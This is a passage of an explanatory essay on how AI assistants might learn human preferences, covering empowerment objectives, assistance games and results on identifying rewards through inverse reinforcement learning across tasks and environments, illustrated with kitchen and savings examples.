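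Emp(πᴴ, πᴬ) = E[Σₜ γᵗ I(aₜᴴ; s⁺ | sₜ)]

where πᴴ and πᴬ are the policies of the human and the assistant, aₜᴴ is the human's action at step t, and s⁺ is a state some random number of steps later. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the human's action reduces uncertainty about that later state.

Suppose the woman who drinks coffee is equally likely to reach for the kettle, for tea, or the coffee machine, for coffee. If both work, her choice determines which drink she gets, and the mutual information between choice and drink is 1 bit. If the coffee machine is unplugged, she gets tea either way, and the mutual information is 0. An assistant that plugs in the machine raises the mutual information to 1 bit without knowing which drink she wants.

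Myers and colleagues proved a link between this quantity and reward. If J is the average reward that the human gets, then, for γ close enough to 1,

√Emp ≤ (β/e) J

so a high empowerment guarantees at least a certain average reward. The proof assumes that the human is Boltzmann-rational with parameter β and that every state remains reachable. It also takes the average over reward functions spread evenly across all the states, as if any outcome were as likely to matter to her as any other. The guarantee therefore covers a whole range of possible people and need not hold for any one of them.

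They tested the assistant in Overcooked with a program that imitated human players. Higher scores are better.

| Kitchen | Empowerment | Reward inference | *AvE* | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The assistant did best in all three kitchens without anyone telling it that soup was worth points. But the comparison was weak, because the reward-inference method did about as well as random actions in two kitchens and much worse in the third. A better reward-inference method might have matched the assistant. The researchers didn't test the assistant with real people.

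### Finishing the obvious

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to assistants that suggest code as a programmer types. Their reasoning is that the programmer has little influence over the result while typing something anyone could have predicted. If x is the next piece of text she writes, and the future text depends on it, then

I(x; future text | text so far) ≤ H(x | text so far)

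where H is the entropy of x, or how unpredictable it is. The assistant should write the predictable parts and stop where she has a real choice to make.

To train such an assistant, Ellis and colleagues cut an existing program off at a random point and use a language model to estimate how probable the rest is. They keep the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold, and train the assistant to suggest it. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6. The running product is 0.99, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.51, so the assistant learns to suggest the first three pieces and leave the fourth to her.

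In simulations with a language model playing the programmer, this raised the success rate on hard coding problems by an average of 192% over an assistant fine-tuned on continuations of ordinary length. Eighteen people then tried the assistant with a looser threshold. Fourteen preferred it to an untrained model whose suggestions were capped at 20 tokens (short pieces of text). It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with the untrained model's 333, and its suggestions were about half as long. People accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the untrained model's, and deleted less of what they had accepted.

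People in the trial liked an assistant that interrupted less. But the trial didn't compare it with an assistant that tries to infer the programmer's goal, so it can't show that inference is unnecessary. The method also involves some inference, because a language model that predicts a programmer's next line well must infer something about what her program is for, even if it never represents her reward.

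### When more control is not what someone wants

Myers and colleagues give an example of how empowerment can go wrong. Having a child limits where a family can go on holiday, but it would be terrible for an assistant to discourage them from having children to keep their options open. Much of what people value involves giving up options, as when they marry, take a job or make a promise.

The woman's savings raise the same problem. She might want to lock them away until she retires so that she can't spend them sooner. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would tend to keep the money where she could reach it. To do better, it would need to know that she wants to limit her own options, which is a fact about her preferences.

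The formula can also undervalue settled habits, because mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the human's own choices. If she chooses between two drinks and picks tea nine mornings out of ten, her choice can carry at most 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit if she were equally likely to pick either.

A predictable line can still be important. A programmer may care more about the standard line that deletes old files than about anything clever in the rest of the program.

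The method also does not specify whose power should grow, because it assumes one human or treats several as one. In a shared house, giving one person control of the thermostat takes it away from everyone else.

### Many programs with the same behaviour

A designer might respond by building an assistant around an assistance game, so that it has to infer what the human wants. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the 2019 Overcooked study, thinks highly of the framework but sees a serious problem with using it this way in deep learning. Training searches for a program that scores well. To get the safety benefits of an assistance game, that program would have to be uncertain about what humans want and reduce its uncertainty by watching them. But training only constrains the program's behavior on the training inputs. Many programs would behave the same way on those inputs, and only some of them reason like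 the assistant in an assistance game. Shah says this is his main reason for not working on assistance games, and that he would be keener if advanced AI looked likely to come from explicit planning or search.

Suppose the assistant is again in the kitchen with a kettle and a coffee machine, and that in training the human touches only one appliance each time before the assistant must make a drink. One program estimates the probability that she wants tea, which rises to 0.88 when she fills the kettle, and so it makes tea. Another makes no such estimate and always makes the drink that matches the first appliance she touches. Both earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor either. If she later fills the kettle, stops, and turns on the coffee machine, the first program's estimate falls back to 0.5, which gives it a reason to ask her. The second still makes tea because she touched the kettle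 first.

Within the training game, an optimal policy must act as if it held the right belief, so how it does so internally hardly matters. Whenever two histories lead to beliefs that require different actions, the policy has to respond to them differently. The results of Mon-Williams and colleagues are consistent with this, since their agents learned about their partners when it helped them to score.

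But the reply covers only histories that occur in training. If a history h has probability zero in training, changing the policy's response to h doesn't change its training reward, so a policy can be optimal in training and do anything after h. The optimality argument therefore gives no reason to expect a sensible response to h, although trained networks often cope with new cases, as several of the Overcooked agents did with new partners.

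Even in training, the policy only needs to distinguish between beliefs that lead to different best actions. If the assistant can't ask questions, it makes tea whether its belief is 0.88 or 0.98, so it can treat the two as the same. The difference would matter if it later gained the ability to ask. In Overcooked, a perfectly calibrated belief would be about how the partner plays, so even an agent proven to reason correctly would have learned nothing about what the partner values.

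AssistanceZero trains its network to output a prediction of the goal, which makes part of the inference visible. When a network has no such output, researchers have to test whether it infers the goal.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

One simple test is to remove the agent's memory. If it does just as well without one, it must be reacting to what it can currently see. Mon-Williams and colleagues found that agents without memory did worse, so information from earlier in the game helped in their kitchens. They also swapped the partner halfway through a game, replacing one who was fast at preparing ingredients with one who was fast at serving. Soup production dropped, then recovered as the agent gave the new partner the job of serving. This rules out a fixed strategy, but an agent could recover either by tracking its partner's speed or by inferring their goals.

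To test whether an assistant has learned its partner's goal or only their habits, an experimenter would have to vary what partners want independently of how they play. Suppose one partner earns points only for tomato soup and another only for onion soup, and the assistant shares its partner's reward but can't see it. In the first kitchen, the tomatoes are on the left, so the partner who needs tomatoes always goes left. The pair then moves to a kitchen with the tomatoes on the right. An assistant that has learned the partner's habit will clear the way to the left, while one that has learned the goal will fetch tomatoes. The usual Overcooked tests can't make this distinction because every partner has the same goal.

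Looking inside the network helps too, but a classifier that can read a fact from an agent's memory doesn't prove that the agent uses it. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared the agent's actions in the same state with partners from early, middle and late in training, and measured the mutual information between action and partner. In all five standard kitchens, it was higher than when they shuffled the partner labels. Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest copying an agent's memory from the end of one game into the start of another with the same partner. If the copy helps only in the same kitchen, the memory probably holds habits specific to that kitchen. If it also helps in a different task where the same person wants the same thing, that is much better evidence that the agent learned a preference.

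If an assistant maximises empowerment, it should fail to help when someone's goal requires closing off options. An experimenter could test for this by asking people to brick up a doorway in a game and checking whether the assistant passes them the bricks.

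## Why can behaviour in one task not reveal preferences across tasks?

Even if training produces an assistant that infers what the human wants, has unlimited data and never miscalculates, it still faces a problem that Ng and Russell described in 2000. A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour, including how the woman makes her morning coffee, because no action is better than any other and so every action is optimal. A reward function that gives 1 for whatever she does in each situation and 0 for everything else also fits her behaviour. Under this second function, she grinds beans and warms cups for the sake of doing so and has no interest in the coffee.

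To choose among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell looked for one under which the person's behaviour beats every alternative by a margin, as Rawat and Rust explain. This excludes the zero reward, but a rule for choosing a reward is not evidence that the person has it. Newer methods have the same limitation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) selects one reward by convention, and notes that popular methods for imitating experts generally do not resolve the ambiguity without further assumptions, such as that the reward depends only on the state.

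The ambiguity does no harm while the task stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that if the human is Boltzmann-rational, every reward function that fits her behaviour ranks all policies in the same order as her true one, so an assistant can act well using any of them. But the proof covers only the environment in which the assistant observed her and the discount factor she used there.

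Whether ambiguity matters therefore depends on what the assistant does next. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) formalises this by comparing the rewards that fit a source of data with the differences between rewards that don't matter for a given application. If all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same decision, the assistant doesn't need to know which one is correct.

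### Staying or leaving

To study what carries over between tasks, Amin and colleagues use the split described earlier, Y = θ⋆ + R, where θ⋆ is the human's general preferences and R is a known task reward. They call two candidates for θ⋆ behaviourally equivalent if they lead to the same optimal policies in every environment and with every R. Once an assistant has narrowed θ⋆ down to a set of equivalent candidates, it can act optimally for the human in any new task without learning more about θ⋆.

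Only one kind of difference turns out to be harmless, which is adding the same constant to the worth of every state. The value of a policy is

Σₛ η(s) (θ⋆(s) + R(s))

where η(s) is the share of time, suitably discounted, that the policy spends in state s. These shares add up to 1, so adding 5 to every state adds 5 to every policy and changes no decision.

If θ and θ′ differ by more than a constant, the difference shows up in some task. There must be two states, i and j, whose difference in worth depends on which candidate is true. When R = −θ′, someone with θ′ finds every state worth zero and has no preference among them, while someone with θ prefers one of i and j to the other. Giving a person the choice between staying in the less preferred state and moving to the preferred one can then separate the two candidates.

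Doubling a whole reward function normally doesn't change the best policy, but doubling θ⋆ alone can, because the task reward R has fixed units. If staying somewhere reduces the task reward by 0.4, a person who values the place at 0.3 leaves and a person who values it at 0.6 stays. Their choices therefore show how strong a preference is as well as its direction.

Amin and colleagues use a simple choice to show how several tasks can identify θ⋆. Suppose a state is worth θ⋆ = 0.3 to the human, who can stay there or leave for a state worth 0. The assistant knows only that θ⋆ lies between −1 and 1. With R = 0 she stays, which shows only that θ⋆ is at least 0.

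An assistant that now settles on 0.01 will copy her perfectly in this task, however often it comes up, so it cannot discover its error there. Then a new task adds R = −0.1 for staying. She stays, because her total is still 0.2, but the assistant calculates a total of −0.09 and leaves.

It could have made a better guess than 0.01 by starting with every value between −1 and 1 equally likely. After seeing her stay, the average of the remaining values would be 0.5. That guess leads to the right choice when R = −0.1 but the wrong choice when R = −0.4, where it would expect to gain 0.1 by staying, while she would lose 0.1 and prefer to leave.

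What the assistant needs is tasks that divide the remaining range. If it can choose R, it can set each new task at the midpoint:

| Task | R for staying | Her total for staying | She | Remaining range for θ⋆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | stays | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.2 | leaves | 0 to 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.25 | 0.05 | stays | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 4 | −0.375 | −0.075 | leaves | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 5 | −0.313 | −0.013 | leaves | 0.25 to 0.313 |
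| 6 | −0.281 | 0.019 | stays | 0.281 to 0.313 |
| 7 | −0.297 | 0.003 | stays | 0.297 to 0.313 |
| 8 | −0.305 | −0.005 | leaves | 0.297 to 0.305 |

Each task halves the range, so after eight tasks its width is 2/2⁸, or about 0.008. In general, the assistant needs O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations to find θ⋆ to within ε, so halving the permitted error takes only one more task. This number doesn't depend on how many states there are. Each demonstration shows what the human would do from every state, and the assistant can set R separately for each state, so it runs all the searches at once.

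The learner doesn't even need to control R. In an earlier paper, *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016), it can change only how actions lead to outcomes, and a logarithmic number of experiments is again enough. Such an experiment could use a lottery. If leaving gives the human her favourite state with probability p and her least favourite otherwise, the value of p at which she switches from staying to leaving shows how much she values her present state relative to those two.

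### Tasks that arrive from outside

A household assistant can rarely choose its tasks, so Amin and colleagues also studied tasks that arrive from outside in any order, even one chosen by an adversary. In each task, the assistant proposes a policy. The human accepts it if its reward is within ε of what her own policy would achieve. Otherwise, the assistant has made a mistake, and she shows it what she would have done.

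Their algorithm treats θ⋆ as a point in a space of d dimensions, one for each number that the assistant has to learn. It keeps track of an ellipsoid, a stretched ball that is certain to contain θ⋆, and acts as if θ⋆ were at the centre, c. Let x list how much time the assistant's policy spends in each state, and let x⋆ do the same for the human's policy. After a mistake, the assistant knows that

(θ⋆ + R) · (x⋆ − x) > ε

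(c + R) · (x⋆ − x) ≤ 0

The top line holds because her policy is better than the assistant's by more than ε. The bottom line holds because the assistant chose the policy that looked best from c. Subtracting one from the other gives

(θ⋆ − c) · (x⋆ − x) > ε

The task reward has dropped out, and what remains shows which side of a plane through the ellipsoid's centre contains θ⋆. The algorithm discards the half on the other side, finds the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the rest, and takes its centre as the new estimate. If there are ten numbers to learn, each mistake reduces the ellipsoid's volume by at least 4%. The algorithm never discards points very close to θ⋆, so the volume can't keep shrinking this way forever and the mistakes must eventually stop.

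The mistakes may take a long time to stop, since the proof allows up to 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε) of them, which is O(d² log(d/ε)). For ten numbers and an ε of 0.01, that is about 1,570 mistakes, compared with eight demonstrations when the assistant chooses the tasks. A better algorithm might make fewer mistakes, but in the worst case the number still grows at least as fast as d log(1/ε), because an opponent can ask about one number at a time and set R so that the assistant's answer is no better than a coin toss.

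These figures assume that the human reveals her whole policy. If she shows only one run through the task, the bound rises to roughly d²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. She must also start that run from the state where the assistant went wrong, because a run from the task's initial state might never reach it.

With a single number to learn, the ellipsoid is an interval. In the stay-or-leave example, it starts as −1 to 1, with its centre at 0. If the first task has R = −0.1, the assistant leaves and the human corrects it, so the interval becomes 0 to 1 and the centre 0.5. If the next task has R = −0.4, the assistant stays and she corrects it again, so the interval becomes 0 to 0.5 and the centre 0.25. If R = −0.4 then comes up every day, the assistant calculates a total of −0.15 and leaves, as she would. It is right every day from then on, so its interval never narrows further.

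When the same task repeats, the assistant can act optimally by copying the human's one demonstration, and it learns nothing more by doing so. In this model, the assistant learns no more from watching the woman make coffee for a month than from watching her for one morning.

The mistake bound means that an assistant can help a person through an endless series of tasks with a limited number of mistakes and without ever identifying θ⋆. But the bound does not limit when the mistakes happen. An assistant might make no mistakes in a thousand tasks because they were all alike, then fail at the first unfamiliar one. Amin and colleagues prove that once no possible task could cause another mistake, the assistant must have found θ⋆ to within ε. But the assistant cannot deliberately reach that point while someone else chooses the tasks.

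They also consider an assistant that can choose R but has to work in one fixed environment. It can identify θ⋆ if the available policies differ enough on every combination of features. If all the policies score the same on some combination, no choice of R will reveal how much the human cares about it. Every way of making coffee leaves the woman's savings untouched, so no bonus or penalty for making coffee can reveal how much financial risk she would accept.

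As Amin and colleagues point out, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning has the same limitation, because the 2016 version keeps both players in a single environment. In the office-supplies game, humans with θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.2 both make two staples, so the assistant treats them alike.

### The hotel with the broken tap

Amin and colleagues assume a human who always chooses the best option. A Boltzmann-rational human reveals more, because how often she chooses each option shows how much better it is for her than the others. The zero reward no longer fits her behaviour, since she would then act at random, but many other rewards still do. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) worked out exactly which rewards fit under a closely related model of human choice.

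With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of n × k numbers. The human's policy provides only k − 1 independent probabilities in each state, because the probabilities add up to 1. This leaves n numbers undetermined, and Cao and colleagues show that they are the values v(s) of being in each state. Someone can fill these in however they like, and the reward function

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

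will produce the observed policy π, where λ sets how random the human is. Her behaviour shows the combined value of what she gets now and what she can expect later, but not how that value divides between the two.

Skalse and colleagues proved that the same kind of ambiguity remains when the human is modelled as Boltzmann-rational, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general sets of states and actions, including continuous ones. More data or a better estimator won't remove this ambiguity, which *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes as a property of the model itself.

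For example, suppose that someone starts the morning with an empty kettle and that γ = 0.9. She can fill it from the tap or open a bottle of water, which she would rather save. Once the kettle is full, she can make tea or pour the water away. Here are two rewards that fit everything she does:

| Action | She wants tea | She likes filling kettles |
|---|---|---|
| Fill from the tap | 0 | 1.8 |
| Fill from a bottle | −0.5 | 1.3 |
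| Make tea | 2 | 0 |
| Pour the water away | 0 | −2 |

The right-hand column adds 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to every action that leads to a full kettle and subtracts 2 from every action that starts with a full kettle. Using the tap and then making tea has a total value of 1.8 in both columns, and each alternative is worse by the same amount in one column as in the other, so the two rewards predict the same behaviour at home.

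Then she stays in a hotel where the tap is dry. If she wants tea, she opens a bottle, which is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.3. An assistant that has learned the reward in the right-hand column gets 1.8 each time it turns the tap, whether or not any water comes out, so it keeps turning the tap all morning. Watching her for one morning in the hotel would have ruled out that reward.

A change in patience can expose the same error. If only bottled water is available and she becomes so impatient that γ falls to 0.2, the tea is no longer worth the trouble, because −0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = −0.1. An assistant using the right-hand reward would still open a bottle for her.

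The assistant would avoid the tap problem if it attached the 1.8 to the kettle becoming full instead of to turning the tap. But attaching rewards to outcomes creates a different ambiguity, which Skalse and Abate illustrate with a slippery floor. A robot that steps right on this floor is equally likely to land on the square directly to its right or on either of the two squares diagonally to the right. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these landings, while a second gives −1 for the square directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal one. Suppose also that steps to the left have the opposite rewards. Under both functions, a step right earns 1 on average and a step left earns −1, so no behaviour on the slippery floor can distinguish them. On a dry floor, where the robot always lands on the square directly beside it, the first function favours going right and the second favours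 going left.

Skalse and Abate proved that in the worst case a learned reward can be as wrong as possible after even a slight change in how the environment works. But when two environments are nearly identical, a reward that fits one and fails badly in the other has to contain enormous numbers, so that a tiny change in probability makes a large difference. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) limit the size of the reward and let it depend only on the state and action. Under these assumptions, they give conditions in which a reward learned from one expert still works after small changes to the environment.

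### How much variation is enough?

Watching the same person in a second environment often removes the ambiguity about their reward. Cao and colleagues proved that two environments, or two discount factors in one environment, identify the reward up to a constant if they differ in the right way. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into a test that a computer can run. Each environment has n unknown values, one per state, so two environments have 2n. The reward for each state and action must be the same in both environments, which gives a system of linear equations. These equations can never determine the constant, so the test checks whether they determine everything else, which they do if their matrix has rank 2n − 1.

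Most variation between environments seems to meet the rank condition. Rolland and colleagues generated random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and the matrix had the required rank of 35 in all 100 attempts. On a grid of 100 squares, seeing the same goal pursued under two conditions was enough, one with a 20% chance of a random move and the other with a 40% chance.

However, passing the test may not be enough when the assistant sees only a limited number of demonstrations. In an example by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, an expert prefers one of two states. In one environment, her actions have no effect on where she ends up. In the other, a single action changes the odds very slightly. This pair of environments passes the test, but a reward with the opposite sign, which favours the other state, fits her behaviour almost perfectly in both. An agent that learns this reward does badly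 in a third environment where actions do control the outcome. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the pass-or-fail test with a measure of how different two environments are.

When demonstrations are hard to obtain but the environment is easy to change, the learner should choose the environment for each demonstration. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily change an object's weight or friction but needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) have the learner cycle through all the available environments until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then requests each demonstration in the environment where it has most left to learn. They proved that the loss from acting on the learned reward falls roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds, no matter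 how many environments are available. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods. In environments outside the available set, some error can remain no matter how many demonstrations the learner sees.

Some preferences stay hidden however many environments the assistant sees. Rolland and colleagues proved this for any environment that includes something the person in it can't influence, such as the weather. If the woman likes sunshine, she gets the same bonus on sunny days whatever policy she follows, so the bonus never affects what she does. The assistant doesn't need to know that she likes sunshine as long as it can't control the weather either, but it does once she asks it to choose where to book her holiday.

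Identifying the reward completely is therefore a stricter requirement than acting well in a new environment. Rolland and colleagues show that any reward that fits the person's behaviour in the old environments will work in a new one exactly when watching the person there would rule out no further rewards. They tested this on a grid where wind pushes the agent. The reward was never identifiable, but they could use an expert's behaviour under four different wind patterns to train an agent that acted optimally under any other.

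These results assume that the experts, who may be different people, all have the same reward function. If an assistant combines demonstrations from two people who want different things, it may find that no single reward function fits both, which would at least reveal the disagreement. Otherwise, it may attribute the difference between the people to the environment and infer a reward function that belongs to neither. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one person whose circumstances change over time, which avoids the problem if her preferences stay the same.

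Adding a second player doesn't remove the ambiguity either. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that a learner watching one player respond to another may not be able to identify the responding player's reward from a single fixed pair of policies. The learner may not even be able to find a reward that leads to approximately the same best responses.

### When one task might be enough

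A single task can sometimes reveal much more than the stay-or-leave example suggests, because that example assumes a human who never makes mistakes. If she is instead Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and makes one choice between staying and leaving, she stays 57% of the time when the state is worth 0.3 and 50% of the time when it is worth 0.01. After a thousand repetitions of the same task, the assistant could probably tell the two values apart. But it would have to know β, since someone with β = 30 and θ⋆ = 0.01 also stays 57% of the time. A new task with R = −0.1 would distinguish this person from the one with β = 1 and θ⋆ = 0.3, who would stay 55% of the time rather than 6%.

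A deadline can also provide some of the information that a second environment would. Someone who wants tea has no reason to fill the kettle a minute before she leaves for her train, but someone who likes filling kettles still does. Near the deadline only immediate rewards matter, while earlier future rewards matter too, so the change in her behaviour as time runs out helps to separate the two. Cao and colleagues proved that this change can identify the reward up to a constant, provided that the reward stays the same over time, the assistant knows what the final state is worth to her, and her actions let her divide her time between the states in enough different ways.

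They also found that one environment can be enough without a deadline if the reward depends only on the state. When every action has a predictable outcome, a chain of choices must connect all the states. If she can choose between tea and coffee in one place and between coffee and juice in another, the assistant can compare all three drinks, even though she never chooses directly between tea and juice. In principle, one rich environment can replace many separate tasks, but only if it contains the choices that matter later. Watching the woman in her kitchen would not reveal how she feels about financial risk, because she doesn't choose between investments there.

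A good prior can make up for a poor environment. If the designer knew that the state in the stay-or-leave example was worth either 0.3 or −0.5 to everyone, watching the human stay once would show which. Skalse and Abate give a more general result. If the true reward belongs to some set of likely rewards with probability 0.95, and the data are enough to identify it within that set, a learner that chooses from the set will be right at least 95% of the time. The set might contain only simple rewards, or rewards like those of other people, perhaps learned from large amounts of text. An assistant with such a prior may know a great deal about the human after one task, but most of its knowledge came from the prior. If the prior is wrong about her, her behaviour in that task may never correct it.

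Most of these theorems concern tasks that share the same states, so applying what was learned about coffee to savings requires a further assumption. The usual one is that every state can be described by a short list of features, such as cost, and that each feature has the same weight in every task. Amin and colleagues' mistake bound then depends on the number of features instead of the number of states. Knowing the features can also make a reward identifiable. Rolland and colleagues modelled a firm whose reward couldn't be identified because its productivity depended partly on chance events outside the firm's control. Once they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment, they could recover all three weights exactly.

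Under the same assumption, the assistant would treat the woman's choice of cheap beans as evidence about how she wants her savings managed. If she buys them only because the shop is on her way home, the assistant will draw the wrong conclusion about her savings.

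## Does a reward learned in one task work in another?

The theorems describe what a perfect learner could infer from behaviour. Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, tested what neural networks learn in practice, using a simulated robot arm on tasks such as closing a drawer or pressing a coffee machine's button. Like Amin and colleagues, they split the reward into a known part for each task and a hidden part, which they call the common-sense reward, that is the same in every task. For a household robot, the hidden part might include handling fragile things carefully, saving electricity and shutting cupboard doors.

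### The speed of a robot arm

For their experiments, Glazer and colleagues invented two very simple common-sense rewards. One was highest when the arm's gripper moved at a speed of 0.8:

r = −C |speed − 0.8|

where C sets how much the preference matters. The other was highest when the commands sent to the arm had a total size of 3. The experts were programs trained on the sum of the task reward and one of these preferences. The learner saw how the experts moved and knew the task reward, so it only had to work out the rest.

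Glazer and colleagues used adversarial IRL, which trains two networks in turn. A discriminator learns to tell the expert's moves from a policy's, and the policy earns reward for moves that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. When training ends, the discriminator contains a learned reward function. Researchers had mostly used this reward to produce a good policy. Glazer and colleagues instead discarded the policy and trained a new agent from scratch on the learned reward.

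In the first experiment, the learner watched 60,000 demonstrations of one task with one target. The policy trained alongside the discriminator picked up the preferred speed, but the new agent did not, even though it had the same task and target. The correlation between the learned reward and the true preference was only 0.18.

Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because a reward that fully explains an expert's behaviour should at least work in the task it came from. The training method probably also contributes. Late in training, the policy already moves much like the expert, so the discriminator is trained on few of the clumsy movements that a new agent starts with. Gleave and Habryka (2018) had already noticed the problem in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They found that the learned reward often overfitted to the policy trained with it, and that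 new policies trained on the reward failed from most random starting points.

Glazer and colleagues then used demonstrations with five targets of a single task, such as a drawer in five different places, and repeated this for five tasks. Finally, they used demonstrations of six different tasks and tested the reward on a task the learner had never seen. The table gives the new agents' average speed and action size as a share of the preferred values.

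| Reward learned from | Tested on | Speed | Action size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five targets of one task | New targets of that task | 82–93% | 90–92% |
| Five targets of one task | Other tasks | 20–50% | 43–63% |
| Six tasks | An unseen task | 86% | 92% |
| Task reward only | The same unseen task | 40% | 52% |
| True preference | The same unseen task | 101% | 98% |

An agent with no learned preference reached 40% of the preferred speed (fourth row), so the 20–50% on other tasks (second row) may reflect no transfer. The comparison is rough because the 40% comes from a different task. With six tasks, the agent's speed on the unseen task was 0.69, compared with 0.81 for the expert and 0.32 with no learned preference. The learned reward's correlation with the true one rose to 0.88.

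In the first two experiments, variety seems to have mattered more than the amount of data, because the five targets supplied fewer demonstrations (50,000) than the single target (60,000). The last experiment used five targets for each of its six tasks, so it may have had more data as well as more variety.

In the first two experiments, every agent completed its task every time, whether or not it had learned the preference, so counting closed drawers would not have shown which agents had learned it.

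### What the arm could not test

The positive result with six tasks depended on knowing the task reward. When Glazer and colleagues had a learner infer the whole reward for each task, its agents completed the task that the earlier learner had not seen only about two thirds of the time and moved at a speed of 0.11, even though this learner had seen demonstrations of it. They argue that task rewards are easy to write, since a camera can check whether a floor is clean. But if the designer's task reward is slightly wrong, the learned part will tend to include a correction for that error, which will then affect other tasks.

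The preferences were also much simpler than a person's. Each was a single number that stayed the same in every situation, whereas someone might want a robot to move quickly when it wipes a table and slowly when a child is nearby. If a method fails to transfer even a preference this simple, that is strong evidence against it, but success is weaker evidence that the same approach would work for preferences about honesty or financial risk.

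No people took part. The artificial experts performed almost perfectly and gave 10,000 demonstrations for each target. The woman who makes coffee every morning would need about 27 years to demonstrate it that many times.

### A changed maze and a disabled ant

Glazer and colleagues concluded that current IRL methods can imitate an expert without learning a proper reward. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced adversarial IRL and reported that its rewards transfer. These conclusions appear to conflict because the two groups meant different things by transfer.

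In adversarial IRL, the discriminator gives the probability that a move came from the expert as

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

where π is the current policy and f is the function it learns. If f can depend freely on the state and action, perfect training ends with f equal to the logarithm of the expert's own probability of taking action a. The learned reward then simply pays an agent for doing what the expert would have done. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into

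f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g depends only on the state and serves as the learned reward. The terms with h account for the value a state has because of what it leads to, like the value of a full kettle to someone who wants tea. Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, actions have predictable outcomes and the states are suitably connected.

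Two tests changed the environment and kept the goal. In the first, an agent learned from demonstrations in a maze where the way round a wall was on the left, then had to reach the same goal when the way round was on the right. It got there consistently only when the learned reward depended on the state alone. When the reward also depended on actions, the agent took the old path, which was now blocked. In the second test, a simulated four-legged "ant" lost the use of its two front legs. An agent trained on the learned reward turned round and crawled forward on its hind legs, scoring 130.3. An agent trained on the true reward scored 315.5, and the policy copied from the original ant, which couldn't move forward at all, scored −58.8.

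Fu and colleagues kept the same goal and changed the environment, while Glazer and colleagues tried to transfer a style of movement to a new task. The proof doesn't cover the second case. A reward that depends only on the state can't express a preference about the size of an action. It can express a preference about speed only if the designer includes speed in the state.

The training algorithm may matter too. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes learning the reward with PPO and training the new agent with soft actor-critic, and reports that this combination works better. Glazer and colleagues used soft actor-critic throughout, so some of their failures might have been avoidable.

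Gleave and Habryka found another weakness in adversarial IRL, using a game where a car must climb to one of two flags. The method worked when the correct flag was always on the same side, but when the side changed at random between episodes, it couldn't reliably learn the goal even from 100 demonstrations. They suspect it works only when the expert has one typical way of acting.

The more successful experiment used an older method in a small grid with dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. Three simulated experts all avoided lava, but one liked silver, one liked gold and one liked both. The learner saw 1,000 demonstrations from each of two experts and only a few from the third, and it assumed that the third expert's reward was probably close to the average of all three. Two demonstrations from the third expert were enough for a nearly optimal policy, while a learner that saw only that expert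 needed at least 50. With no demonstrations from the third expert, however, every method failed when that expert liked only silver or only gold, because the other experts' demonstrations could show that lava was bad but not which metal the third expert wanted.

### Newer rewards

Recent work has shown that some IRL methods do produce rewards that can train a new agent, so the broadest version of Glazer and colleagues' conclusion is wrong. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) had a language model write reward functions as Python code and repeatedly revise them to give high scores to an expert's states and low scores to others. On the standard ant, with all its legs, agents trained on these rewards scored about 5,700 or 6,100, depending on the language model, compared with 6,200 for agents trained on the true reward. A person can also read the code and notice, for example, that speed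 is missing from it. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) likewise reports rewards that can train capable agents in a maze and a simulated kitchen.

A reward that can train an agent in the environment where it was learned may still fail in others. After 100 demonstrations, Villin and colleagues tested their learned rewards in 1,000 unseen environments with the same goal and recorded the largest loss. It was 0.18 for a reward learned in one environment and 0.03 for a reward learned across ten evenly varied environments. Copying the expert's behaviour from one environment, without inferring a reward, did slightly better than the one-environment reward, with a loss of 0.15. When the ten environments were less evenly varied, the losses were 0.24 for the one-environment reward, 0.13 for the ten-environment reward and 0.20 for copying.

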